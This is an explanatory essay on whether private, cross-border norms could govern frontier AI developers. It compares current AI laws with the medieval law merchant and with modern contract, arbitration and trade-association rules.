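# Transnational private norms as governance for frontier AI developers

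## What is a transnational private norm, and what problem would it solve for frontier AI?

A transnational private norm is a rule of conduct that non-state actors make and intend to apply in more than one country. Merchants, banks and sports federations have made such rules, and lawyers have long argued over how far these can govern a field without state backing. The same question now applies to frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These few companies are based in a few countries, and they offer their models under many national laws that nobody has reconciled.

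### One release, several laws

A developer that trains a model in California and sells access to it in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea must deal with four legal systems. California's law applies on the basis of training. Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it requires those with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it (the AGORA database's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). EU law applies on the basis of sale. *Article 2* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies on the basis of users and covers foreign providers that serve users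 there, according to AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*. The United Kingdom has no AI statute, and the developer answers to whichever existing regulator has jurisdiction, such as the Financial Conduct Authority for finance or the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data (Observer's *Why Clarity, Not Control, Will Define the Global Race to Govern A.I.*, 2026).

The US federal government can also impose restrictions at short notice. Observer reports that in June 2026 the Department of Commerce suspended access to two newly released Anthropic models under export controls, then lifted the controls three weeks later. More state law is also coming. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists a New York act that takes effect in January 2027 and annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028.

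These laws only partly overlap. While a large developer is using a model only internally, it must already send California regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, but the EU Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Once the model is released, both laws apply to it.

In much of the rest of the world, developers face very little binding law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules in force on 30 July 2026 in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, which range from risk assessment to incident reporting. Yet only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model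 developers to evaluate their models. A private norm might therefore give developers a single standard where laws overlap, as well as a standard where the law sets none.

National legislatures are badly placed to do either job alone. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) points out that AI regulation has effects abroad that lawmakers have limited ability and willingness to control. Separate national approaches then tend to conflict, which burdens anyone subject to more than one.

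### The forms a private norm can take

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) reports six ways to govern AI globally: ethical codes and councils, industry self-governance, contracts and licensing, standards, international agreements, and domestic laws that apply abroad. Governments make the last two. Companies can make the other four, which in practice cover five kinds of rule.

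A custom, or trade usage, is a practice that members of a trade follow so regularly that they expect one another to observe it. It need not be written down. A technical standard is a written specification, usually drafted by an expert committee. A code is a written set of measures for a whole trade, though an EU code of practice is only partly private, because firms follow it to show that they meet a legal duty. A pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a public promise that the law did not require the company to make. The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 are a recent example. They expressly do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). A contract term binds only the parties who agreed to it, but a court will ordinarily enforce it as it stands.

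One rule can pass through several of these forms. A company might start testing whether its models could help with biological weapons out of its own caution, then publicly promise to continue. A standards committee might later write the test down, and a large customer might finally require it in a contract. The company's conduct hardly changes along the way, but each step changes who can complain if the testing stops.

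Writers on the subject often call such rules soft law, but "soft" describes how firmly a rule binds rather than who made it. Erdélyi and Goldsmith adopt a definition by the political scientists Abbott and Snidal, who grade a rule by its precision, by the legal obligation it creates, and by whether it delegates interpretation and enforcement to a third party. Hard law is binding, is precise or can become so through adjudication or further rules, and has a third party to oversee it; soft law falls short on at least one of these counts. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed in September 2026, falls short on all three. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it has no legal force, leaves open what an auditor must test, and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. A detailed supply contract with an arbitration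 clause is just as private but quite hard.

A transnational legal order is a larger unit. The socio-legal scholars Halliday and Shaffer define it as formalized legal norms, and the organizations and people around them, that "authoritatively order the understanding and practice of law across national jurisdictions". A pledge or a standard can at most become part of one. According to Erdélyi and Goldsmith, norms become authoritative only if they are accepted as legitimate and become established in institutions; otherwise they remain formal or symbolic and don't change behaviour.

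### When a practice becomes a custom

Lawyers treat a practice as a custom when people follow it regularly and accept it as an obligation. If every developer announced its models on weekdays, that would not be a custom unless developers also accepted this as an obligation.

Commercial law requires only a mild form of the second element. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have enacted for commercial dealings, a practice must be regular enough to justify an expectation that it "will be observed with respect to the transaction in ...". In New York's version (New York State Senate, *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade*, 2014), the party relying on a usage must prove its existence and scope as facts, and the express terms of a contract prevail over a usage that contradicts them. Trans-Lex, an online collection of transnational commercial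 law, sets the American definition beside the article on usages in the UN convention on international sales, which is also based on the practice of parties to the same type of contract in the same trade.

A usage need not be old. The official comments on an earlier version of the American section, reproduced in Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, abandon the English requirement that a custom be "ancient or immemorial". They recognise new usages that "the great majority of decent dealers" follow, even if dissidents ready to cut corners disagree. A practice that AI developers adopted three years ago is therefore not too new to qualify as a usage.

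Custom in international law requires more than custom in commerce. The Statute of the International Court of Justice describes it as a general practice accepted as law, and in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969 the court held that states must follow the practice because they believe the law obliges them, not merely out of habit. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, concluded in 2018 that the conduct of companies does not itself contribute to forming customary international law. Frontier developers can therefore create custom only in the commercial sense. That kind of custom mainly helps to interpret agreements between people in the trade, and a bystander harmed by a model has no such agreement.

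California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major AI developers had "voluntarily established" the use and publication of safety frameworks as an "industry best practice", but added that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. This is good evidence that developers regularly observe the practice, but weaker evidence that they accept it as an obligation, since a company that stresses that it acts voluntarily keeps open the freedom to stop. The unevenness also affects how much a party relying on the practice could claim. According to the official comments, a party relying on a well-established usage whose details vary can claim at least the minimum that the evidence demonstrates. If that party also fairly shows a dominant pattern, it may ask the judge or jury to decide whether the agreement included that pattern. By analogy, a court might readily find a usage of publishing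 some framework, but anyone relying on a particular danger threshold or safeguard would first have to show that it dominates in the trade.

### Which court, whose law, and what a contract can settle

Suppose a bank in Seoul buys access to a Californian developer's model, the system exposes customer records, and the bank sues. Conflict of laws, which many countries call private international law, determines which country's courts may hear the case, which country's law decides it, and whether courts elsewhere, perhaps in California where the developer keeps its assets, will enforce the result. The court and the law can come from different places, so a Korean court might hear the case and apply Californian law. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) also separates jurisdiction from applicable law, and adds that international arbitrators may need to reason from established trade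 practices, known as the *lex mercatoria* or law merchant.

The bank and the developer can settle much of this in advance. Their contract can name Californian law and send disputes to arbitrators in Singapore, and courts in most countries will respect the choice. Much of contract law consists of default rules, which apply unless the parties' agreement or custom displaces them. Neither can displace a mandatory rule. The official comments on the American code give the example of the requirement that certain sales contracts be in writing.

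The parties have even less control over a regulator's law. The bank and the developer can negotiate what they owe each other, but the EU Act imposes public-law duties on the developer. The authorities who enforce those duties are not party to the contract, and it cannot limit their powers. To decide whether the Act applies, an EU official will check whether the developer placed the model on the Union market, not which law the parties chose. The developer can change the answer only by changing the facts, for instance by staying out of Europe. The EU's Rome I Regulation makes the same distinction. It lets parties choose the law that governs their contract but still allows courts to apply certain overriding mandatory provisions.

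### Laws that differ and laws that collide

Most differences between regulators are tolerable. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If another country allowed ten days, a developer could satisfy both governments by reporting to each within ten. Similarly, a California state office may designate federal reporting rules that are equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares its intent to follow those federal rules, and meets them, also complies with the state's.

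Sometimes neither law is stricter on every point. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison which found that SB 53 and the EU Act differ in the categories of harm they cover. A developer then has to work through both lists instead of just the longer one, which is expensive but feasible.

A true conflict, in which one country's law requires what another's forbids, cannot be managed in that way. Suppose one government orders a developer to hand over the full results of a hacking test, and another classifies those results and prohibits their export. A developer subject to both governments cannot obey both. A legislature can avoid such conflicts by writing an exception, though perhaps only for those it cares about. SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to comply with "any federal or state law" and to protect US national security, but not to comply with foreign law. Shared industry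 practice cannot resolve the conflict at all, because a practice that obeyed one government would break the other's law. Private norms can produce uniform conduct only where mandatory rules leave developers a choice.

### The proposal

That space may still be large. The case for filling it with private norms is that a developer trains a model once, at great expense, and can sell it everywhere. If the few companies able to do this followed the same practices in training, testing and release, users in Lagos and Munich would get the same safeguards without a treaty or a court ruling on whose law prevails. Schwab and colleagues report that a practitioner calls the likely route "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments develop into shared assessments, then convergent standards, and then market expectations that work much as regulation does.

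Companies can also revise a practice faster than parliaments can amend a law. The EU, for example, postponed the high-risk duties in its AI Act from August 2026 to December 2027 after months of negotiation. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) defends voluntary consensus standards, which are developed through open processes with many kinds of participant, as the most promising "second-best" when practical constraints put ideal governance out of reach. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports a similar argument from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who contend that evolving industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could address cybersecurity risks and avoid a "race to the bottom".

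Schwab and colleagues review one argument that AI compliance is divisible because the developer can keep the model identical across markets and vary only the documents around it, with full disclosure for Europe and less elsewhere. Offering the same model everywhere would then not guarantee that the developer behaves the same way everywhere. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice work on the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost too much and the strictest version becomes the global one. The proposal is therefore stronger for rules about training and testing a model than for rules about reporting on it.

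Few supporters of private norms want them to operate without any government involvement. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes private standards bodies that operate across American state lines, but a government commission would license them and certified developers would gain protection from some lawsuits. When AI executives offered the G7 governments a common standards process in 2026, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* urged the leaders to accept only if government and civil society took part and the results were enforceable. Natorski, writing about agreements among governments, finds that states remain the decisive decision-makers even when companies participate. Purely private norms are still worth assessing separately, because if a norm works only when a government licenses or punishes developers,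 someone must again decide which government that should be.

To govern across borders without that help, shared practice would need content, compliance, enforcement and legitimacy. The content has to be an instruction specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a developer followed it. "Prudence at the frontier", a theme of the Dumfries House Principles, is too vague for that. Developers have to comply even when it means losing their lead, and compliance has to extend to developers that never agreed to the rule, since one of them could release what the others hold back. Enforcement requires somebody outside the company who can impose consequences for a breach. Public evaluators do not yet fill that role in most places, since almost none of those in Schwab and colleagues' sample had power to act on what they found.

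A norm is legitimate when the people who live under it accept the authority of those who made it, and across borders those people hold different moral views. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that overreliance on industry for technical standards creates a "democratic deficit", because writing standards involves choices about values that publicly accountable bodies should make. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so the objection comes partly from inside the industry.

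## Did medieval merchants really govern themselves by custom?

Historians who have checked the medieval records mostly reject the story that traders made their own law, the *lex mercatoria* or law merchant, from their own practice, although part of the economics built on that story holds up. The law merchant is the usual precedent for private rules that cross borders. If merchants from many jurisdictions once governed themselves this way, frontier developers might be able to do the same. The legal scholar Stephen Sachs notes in *From St. Ives to Cyberspace* (2005) that recent writers treat global corporations as descendants of these traders and urge them to replace conflicting national laws with a law of their own.

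### The traditional account

The idea of a universal merchant law dates back to at least 1473, when the English Chancellor agreed that a foreign merchant should not have to face a common-law jury. He said the case belonged under the law of nature, which some called law merchant, a "law universal throughout the world". Gerard Malynes, a merchant who published *Consuetudo, vel Lex Mercatoria* in 1622, described a customary law that all kingdoms approved and no prince had established.

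Later scholars presented this as history. William Mitchell conceded in 1904 that almost every town had its own variety of law merchant, but held that the leading principles were the same everywhere. Harold Berman wrote that merchants organised the international fairs and formed the courts that governed them. Leon Trakman argued that modern law should reinforce merchants' ability to regulate themselves, not displace it, according to *Spontaneous Order & the Law Merchant*, a summary of his 1980–81 article. Benson (2010) makes the boldest claim, that a "privately produced, privately adjudicated and privately enforced" body of custom governed virtually all commerce in Europe and the Middle East by the end of the eleventh century.

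This account combines three claims: the rules were uniform, merchants judged the disputes, and the system worked without a state. Any one of them could be true without the others. Enforcement without a state is the hardest part to explain. A merchant who sold bad cloth at a fair in Champagne, in north-eastern France, could be back in Italy before the buyer found the fault. A judgment against him would seem useless if nobody could seize his goods.

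### How a judge without police could keep traders honest

In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) offered an answer in the form of a game. Two traders meet, and each decides whether to be honest or cheat. If both are honest, each earns 1. If only one cheats, he earns α, which is more than 1, and his victim loses β. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Whatever the other does, each trader does better by cheating, so both cheat if they meet only once.

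The prospect of future trade can change this. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit due in the next round. It is close to 1 for people who trade often and close to 0 for someone who will trade only once. In a simplified case, cheating pays 2 once, honest trade pays 1 every round, and nobody deals with a known cheat again. An honest trader can expect 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), while a cheat gets 2 and then nothing. Honesty is the better choice only if 1/(1 − δ) is at least 2, so exclusion deters only traders whose δ is at least ½. If cheating paid 7, δ would have to be at least six-sevenths.

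Milgrom and colleagues prove that even if a cheat never meets his victim again, strangers can punish him, provided they know what he did. In a large trading community, they usually don't know. If no two traders ever meet twice and nobody knows a partner's past, the only equilibrium is for everyone to cheat every time.

The paper fills this gap with a judge who also keeps records. Each round then has six steps:

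1. Before trading, each trader may pay the judge a fee, Q, to ask whether the partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two traders deal with each other, honestly or not.
3. A trader who paid for a query may complain to the judge, at a cost of C. A trader who skipped the query may not.
4. If the complainant was honest and the partner cheated, the judge awards damages, J.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay. Paying costs him f(J), which is at least J and may be much more if his wealth is in distant land.
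6. The judge permanently records any judgment that the cheat leaves unpaid.

Traders deal honestly only when both have made a query and neither has an unpaid judgment. A cheat who refuses to pay therefore loses all his future trade, even though no officer touches his property. Everyone has reason to follow these rules if and only if

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

The left side is the value of all later trade after query fees. It must be at least the cost of paying the judgment, or the cheat would rather give up trading than pay. The right side sets a minimum for the judgment. The judgment must cost the cheat at least α − 1, his gain from cheating instead of trading honestly. It must also cover the victim's cost of complaining, or victims would stay silent and the judge would have nothing to record.

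If queries are free and complaints are cheap, the threshold in the simplified case is again ½. A query fee that takes half the profit of honest trade raises it to ⅔. In the paper's most extreme example, cheating pays 7, a query takes a third of the profit, a complaint costs 3, and transferring assets destroys half their value. The system still works if δ is at least 0.9, because future trade is then worth about 6, just enough to make paying the judgment worthwhile.

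Linking complaints to queries also gives traders a reason to pay for checks. Checking a stranger's record helps the whole community by making cheating riskier, but a selfish trader would leave that expense to others. Under the paper's rules, a trader who skips the check has no remedy if his partner cheats him, so he pays the fee to protect himself.

The judge might also be corrupt. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to report falsely that a trader has an unpaid judgment unless the trader bribes him. Traders can resist by refusing both the bribe and the query, which costs the judge his fee, but they have to value the future more for this to work. With a negligible fee, the threshold for how much they must value it rises from one-half to two-thirds in the simplified case. The paper doesn't solve the problem of judges who take bribes from real cheats to hide their records,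 which looks harder.

The model shows that such a system could work, but it is not evidence that one existed. Milgrom and colleagues call it a stylisation of no particular place or date, and they concede that it doesn't explain how news of a cheat travelled between trading centres. The Champagne fairs, as they describe them, also involved considerable coercion, since those in charge controlled entry and imprisoned merchants they caught cheating.

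### The letters from Cairo and the courts of Champagne

The economist Avner Greif provided some of the historical support for the reputation theory. In 1989 he wrote about the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and whose letters survived in the storeroom of a Cairo synagogue. A merchant who sent goods overseas had to trust an agent he could not watch. Greif argued that the Maghribis hired agents from within their own group and collectively refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member. In his account, news of cheating spread through their letters, and courts mattered little.

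The economic historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie re-examined this evidence and disagreed. They argued that the Maghribis used formal legal mechanisms and did business with outsiders, and that none of Greif's examples proved that a closed coalition existed. Greif responded that many of the legal cases they cited had nothing to do with long-distance trade, in which he still considered courts marginal. The dispute is about whether the whole group punished cheats and how much merchants relied on courts. Even if Greif is right, the Maghribis were a close community whose members wrote to one another constantly, and their methods might not work among strangers.

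The evidence on Champagne is more damaging, because Milgrom and colleagues named those fairs in their title. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts there. They attribute both the fairs' success and their decline to the policies of the public authorities. Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs Lessons for Development* (2015) goes further and says the fairs had no private judges, and that a dedicated public court sat throughout each one. This evidence doesn't affect the inequality, but it removes the best-known example of merchants enforcing contracts privately.

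### Who ruled the fair of St Ives

England has better records of ordinary disputes. St Ives, a village in Huntingdonshire, held a large fair every Easter that drew merchants from as far away as Italy. Fourteen of the fair court's annual rolls survive from the years 1270 to 1324, the fullest series from any English fair before the Black Death. Sachs (2002) used them to test the traditional account in his undergraduate thesis, *The ‘Law Merchant’ and the Fair Court of St. Ives*, which he later revised into the article on cyberspace.

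The fair belonged to the abbot of Ramsey under a grant King Henry I made in 1110. The abbot or his representatives appointed the steward who presided over the court, along with its bailiffs and clerks. The abbot collected the fines, and his men seized the goods of absent defendants and took some defendants to jail. He guarded these powers even against the Crown. In 1291 a man named Hamon began measuring canvas at the fair on the authority of a letter from a royal official. The fair's officers arrested him, and he got the post only after surrendering the letter.

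Merchants did decide cases. In 1311 two servants of another abbot claimed a horse that a creditor was having seized, and the creditor objected that only the owner could swear to owning it. The court assembled all the merchants at the fair, native and foreign, and they ruled that servants could swear in "this and similar cases". Villagers at King's Ripton, another of the abbey's manors, answered legal questions in much the same way while the lord's steward presided. Sachs therefore regards the merchants' role as a normal part of English local justice, rather than the sign of independence it is in the traditional account.

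He found very little private enforcement. Only one of the published cases clearly mentions a private arbitrator, and the defendant in that case still had to pay the court 12 pence to cover both sides' fines. He also found no organised boycott of cheats. Some defendants appear in the rolls repeatedly, which suggests they kept trading.

The king's law also applied at the fair, though unevenly. Before 1275 a creditor could seize goods from a debtor's fellow townsmen. A royal statute of that year ended the practice for English towns, and such seizures disappear from the rolls. The court modified or ignored some other statutes. In practice, the local lord governed St Ives within loose royal limits.

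### One custom or many?

The published rolls contain 332 cases, and the court cited the law merchant in only eleven of them. Even those eleven are inconsistent. A man who claimed some seized casks of wine had to bring five others to swear in his support, but in two other cases two supporters were enough to prove ownership.

Customs varied between towns. If a defendant at St Ives failed to appear, his seized goods went to the creditor when the fair closed, according to a record of 1255. Stamford kept such goods for a year and a day, and Boston kept them until its next fair. Rules of sale differed too. At St Ives, a small payment known as a God's penny made a sale final. In Preston the seller could still withdraw by repaying double, and in Waterford the buyer could withdraw by paying ten shillings.

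People in the trade disagreed about what the law merchant required. In 1315 the cloth merchant Simon Dederic sued the abbot of Ramsey in the royal courts because the St Ives court had given his goods to a creditor. Dederic insisted that the law merchant required every fair in the realm to keep such goods until the following year, while the abbot's bailiff insisted that it required the court to hand them over as soon as the fair closed. The judges summoned forty-eight merchants from four cities to settle the question, but no verdict survives.

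Fair courts did not form a single system either. The St Ives court heard complaints that courts in Cambridge and Leicester had failed to do justice, and it did not treat another court's decision as final. Sachs accepts that merchants in many places probably wanted quick and fair hearings that respected their customs. He thinks local customs may have grown alike because traders had similar needs, without any common body of law spreading across Europe.

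Sachs's evidence comes mainly from one English fair over about fifty years, so it cannot rule out greater uniformity elsewhere. But Mitchell's wider survey doesn't support the traditional account either. Sachs points out that Mitchell reported substantial disagreement across Europe on nearly every question of sale and contract he discussed, including whether an unwritten contract was binding. The principles Mitchell found everywhere mostly concerned procedure.

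### Contracts, brokers and ordinary courts

Despite its title, the medieval legal treatise *Lex Mercatoria* gives little support to the idea that merchants had their own code. A London lawyer probably wrote it in the late thirteenth century, and Mary Elizabeth Basile and colleagues published an edition and translation in 1998. It lists only three general differences between mercantile law and the common law of the royal courts. Mercantile law was faster, it made a defendant's guarantors liable for the full award, and it did not let a defendant clear himself by oath. The author calls common law the "mother" of mercantile law and says that people who could sue under either chose the common law "more often than not".

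Even this short list was not true everywhere. Defendants at St Ives cleared themselves by oath in scores of cases. Sachs suspects that parts of the treatise describe what its author wished for rather than what courts did. Basile and colleagues also question the standard translation of the Latin phrase *secundum legem mercatoriam* as "according to the law merchant". They prefer "according to mercantile law", which does not suggest a single universal code.

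Long-distance trade flourished even though merchant law varied so much. The legal historian Emily Kadens argued in a 2012 article that the most widespread parts of commercial law came from contracts and statutes, not from custom. A contract can be copied word for word in another city, whereas a custom depends on people who already know it. Visiting merchants could also hire brokers, so they did not need to master each town's customs.

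Kadens (2004) accepted that a distinct set of merchant laws had appeared, but argued that merchant custom operated within a framework of official police power and might have failed without it. In *The Medieval Law Merchant*, Kadens (2015) went further. She compared the story of merchant self-government with evidence of how medieval trade worked, and concluded that merchants had little need for a specialised law because trading infrastructure was well developed and local governments protected their legal rights. Both accounts leave room for custom, but neither describes merchants governing themselves without public authorities.

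*One More Time With Feeling*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, an American research institute, defends merchant self-governance against the objection that private arbitration always depends on a state in the background. Whether it does is a better question than whether merchants had their own courts, because people may settle out of court precisely to avoid what a court would do to them. At St Ives, though, the abbot exercised power directly through his officers, who ran the court and carried out its orders.

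### How English judges absorbed merchant custom

Over the following centuries the royal courts took over more commercial disputes. At first a party relying on a merchant custom had to prove it, and the courts could reject a custom that was uncertain or inconsistent with the law. Sir Edward Coke described the law merchant as part of the common law as early as 1608, but judges still had to work out which practices that included.

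John Holt, Chief Justice from 1689 to 1710, accepted much of the merchants' practice on bills of exchange, which are written orders to pay money. He would not automatically extend it to promissory notes, which are written promises to pay. In *Clerke v Martin* (1702) he refused to let the holder of a note sue as if it were a bill, and complained that the financiers of Lombard Street were trying to give laws to the royal courts. The financiers' practice was already common, but it took an Act of Parliament two years later to make judges enforce it.

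Lord Mansfield, Chief Justice from 1756 to 1788, was more willing to learn from merchants. He used special juries of merchants in the City of London, asked them how their trade worked, and turned their answers into legal rules for later cases. This gave merchants influence over the law, but they could not easily undo a rule once judges had adopted it. In *Edie v East India Company* (1761), witnesses testified to a custom that limited how the holder of a certain kind of bill could pass it on. The court ordered a new trial because earlier decisions had settled the point and evidence of a contrary custom could not change it.

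Once the royal courts had absorbed merchants' practices, they could apply the same rules throughout England, where customs had earlier differed from town to town. But those rules were national. France had put much of its commercial law into a royal ordinance in 1673, so a trader who dealt with both countries could again face two different laws.

### What survives of the precedent

The medieval evidence does not support the claim that merchants made and enforced a uniform law without the state. It does show a more modest arrangement that worked, in which people who knew the trade helped decide disputes, often quickly, while a public authority compelled defendants to appear and pay. Their knowledge shaped the rules even though they did not control the court. Kadens's work also suggests that contracts may carry a rule across borders more reliably than custom does.

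The reputation model also still holds as an account of what private enforcement requires. Court rolls cannot show that reputation was unimportant, because they record only disputes that reached a court, not traders whom others quietly avoided. Sachs himself thinks merchants would have hesitated to give credit to a convicted thief. But the rolls do show that traders, at least at St Ives, had more than reputation to rely on.

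Some of the model's conditions are easier to meet among frontier developers than among medieval merchants, because there are only a few developers and each can watch what the others publish and release. But the model also requires a victim who knows about the breach and future partners who will refuse to deal with the offender. If a developer skips a safety test, the people at risk may never have dealt with it and may never find out. The discount factor is also a problem, because a developer that expects one release to give it a lasting lead has much to gain from breaking a norm now and little reason to fear exclusion later.

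## How do private commercial rules work across borders today?

Private commercial rules work across borders today mainly because businesses write them into contracts and national courts usually enforce those contracts or the awards arbitrators make under them. Unwritten custom matters much less than it does in the modern theory of the law merchant. As at St Ives, a public authority backs the traders' own rules and judgments, though in some trades it rarely has to act.

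### The revival of the 1960s

Gaillard (1995), in *Thirty Years of Lex Mercatoria*, traces the modern debate over the law merchant to 1964, when two law professors, Berthold Goldman in Dijon and Clive Schmitthoff in London, revived the subject by each publishing a study of it. Both had seen companies in different countries adopt the same standard clauses for sales, shipping and finance, and take their disputes to arbitrators instead of courts.

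Schmitthoff and Goldman disagreed about where transnational commercial law got its force, as Berger explains in *History & Modern Evolution of Transnational Commercial Law*. Schmitthoff thought this law existed only because national laws let parties settle their own terms, so it would shrink if a parliament narrowed that freedom. Goldman regarded it as a third legal system, independent of both national law and the public international law that binds states. In the most radical version of Goldman's view, which Berger adopts, this system overrides even the mandatory rules of the national law that would otherwise apply.

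Goldman appealed to the medieval precedent, which historians have since largely rejected. He also had few merchant customs to collect, because states already produced so much commercial law, according to Cuniberti's *Three Theories of Lex Mercatoria*. Supporters therefore added treaties, model contracts and general principles of law. Berger now maintains an online list of more than 140 principles. Gaillard instead proposes that arbitrators survey the national laws connected to a dispute and apply the solution that most of them share. Under both approaches, much of the content comes from national law. Cuniberti cites Celia Wasserstein Fassberg, who could not find a single rule unique to the *lex mercatoria*.

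### Letters of credit

A coffee exporter in Vietnam wants to be paid before shipping, but the German buyer wants the coffee on a ship before paying. A letter of credit solves this problem because the buyer's bank promises to pay once the exporter presents certain documents, such as an invoice and the shipping line's receipt for the cargo.

Nearly all such letters follow the Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits, whose current version, UCP 600, took effect in July 2007. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a private business organisation based in Paris, writes these rules through its banking commission. UCP 600 applies only when the text of the letter says so, and the parties can change or exclude any article.

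The central rule is that banks deal with documents, not goods. If the documents comply, the bank must pay, even if the buyer complains that the goods are defective. The bank has at most five banking days after presentation to examine the documents. If it refuses them, it must send one notice listing every discrepancy, and if it misses the deadline, it can no longer object. An outsider would need little more than the file and a calendar to check whether a bank had followed these rules.

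The ICC offers expert decisions on disputes, but they bind the parties only if the parties agree. Otherwise national courts decide. A bank that ignores a judgment risks the seizure of its assets, and other banks may stop accepting its letters of credit, which would end its business in trade finance. National law also fills gaps in the rules, such as fraud, which UCP 600 does not cover. Courts therefore apply their own law when a buyer asks them to stop payment on forged documents.

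### The UNIDROIT Principles

The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts cover general contract law, from forming an agreement to damages for breaching it. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome, sponsored about a dozen academics to write them. Cuniberti notes that the drafters started from national contract laws rather than merchant practice, and sometimes chose rules that few countries had. One such rule lets a party ask to renegotiate when events make performance far more burdensome, a right that many national laws reject. So although no parliament enacted the Principles, they are far from being law that merchants made for themselves.

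A company can become subject to the Principles by naming them in its contract, but they can also apply without the company having chosen them. If a contract doesn't specify the governing law, the ICC's arbitration rules let the tribunal apply "the rules of law which it determines to be appropriate", and a tribunal may decide that the Principles qualify.

Once the Principles apply, Article 1.9 binds the parties to any usage, even an unwritten one, that is widely known and regularly observed in their trade internationally, unless applying it would be unreasonable. Praštalo, in *Reimagining usages of international trade in the era of artificial intelligence (AI)*, points out that this holds even if neither party knew of the usage. In his example, one party discovers a usage after signing, finds it helpful, and can hold the other to it. A new AI company's contracts could be subject to a practice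 of older developers in the same way.

UNIDROIT runs no tribunal and cannot force a company that loses an arbitration to comply. The arbitrators have no officers to collect payment, and their work ends once they issue an award. If the loser will not pay, the winner has to ask a national court to enforce the award.

### How the New York Convention makes courts enforce awards

The 1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards, known as the New York Convention, obliges courts in more than 170 countries to help that winner. Suppose that the Seoul bank whose customer records leaked through a Californian developer's model had agreed with the developer to arbitrate in Singapore. Enforcement would then run as follows:

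1. If either side sues in an ordinary court, the other can ask that court to send the dispute to arbitration. The court must do so unless the arbitration agreement is invalid or unworkable.
2. The arbitrators hear the case in Singapore and order the developer to pay, say, $5 million.
3. If the developer refuses, the bank takes the award and the arbitration agreement to a court in California, where the developer has assets.
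4. The developer can resist only on a short list of grounds. It might prove that the arbitration agreement was invalid, that nobody gave it proper notice, that the arbitrators went beyond the dispute, or that a court in Singapore has annulled the award. The Californian court may also refuse if its own law does not allow arbitration of such a dispute or if enforcement would violate public policy.
5. If none of these grounds applies, the court enforces the award as it would a judgment, and officers can seize the developer's money.

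The Californian judge does not ask whether the arbitrators understood the contract correctly. This is a large concession by states, because a court may have to enforce a decision it would not have reached. It even extends to awards that rest on no national law. Cuniberti lists decisions by courts in Austria (1982), England (1987) and France (1991) that upheld awards based on the *lex mercatoria* or similar principles.

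No treaty on court judgments has nearly as many members as the Convention, so an arbitral award is often easier to enforce abroad than a judgment. But the Convention helps only people who have agreed to arbitrate. If the leak also harmed the bank's customers, they could not use the bank's award or demand an arbitration of their own.

### Cotton and diamonds

Some trades rarely need the courts. In *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, Bernstein (2001) used interviews and decades of arbitration files to study American cotton merchants and the mills that buy from them. She found that they had almost entirely opted out of the public legal system, and that their private system had lasted since the mid-1800s.

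Trade associations write the rules for the cotton trade. The merchants' and mills' associations jointly adopt the Southern Mill Rules, which cover sales to mills. Their interests often conflict, so a rule change could take a couple of years. The Memphis Cotton Exchange makes the rules for trade between merchants. Its ninety member firms handled about 75 percent of the American trade and 35 percent of the world's. Internationally, the Liverpool Cotton Association's rules governed roughly half of all cotton contracts.

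Merchants accept these rules by joining an association, which in most cases also obliges them to arbitrate disputes with other members. Mills and merchants have no such duty to each other, but most of their contracts adopt the Southern Mill Rules and the arbitration that goes with them. Two arbitrators, one from each side of the trade, decide each case from documents with the parties' names removed. In Memphis, cases from 1978 to 1991 took an average of 39 days.

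A merchant who ignores an award faces expulsion, which the associations publicise widely, and other traders are then very reluctant to deal with him. Mills do not face expulsion, but word spreads among merchants and bankers, and a defaulting mill may have to pay more for its cotton or pay cash before delivery. Even after bankruptcy, a merchant who wants to return to the trade must in practice repay his old trading partners in full, including debts the court cancelled. For lesser breaches, Bernstein describes traders who refuse to deal for a while or spread a little gossip, and then go back to cooperating.

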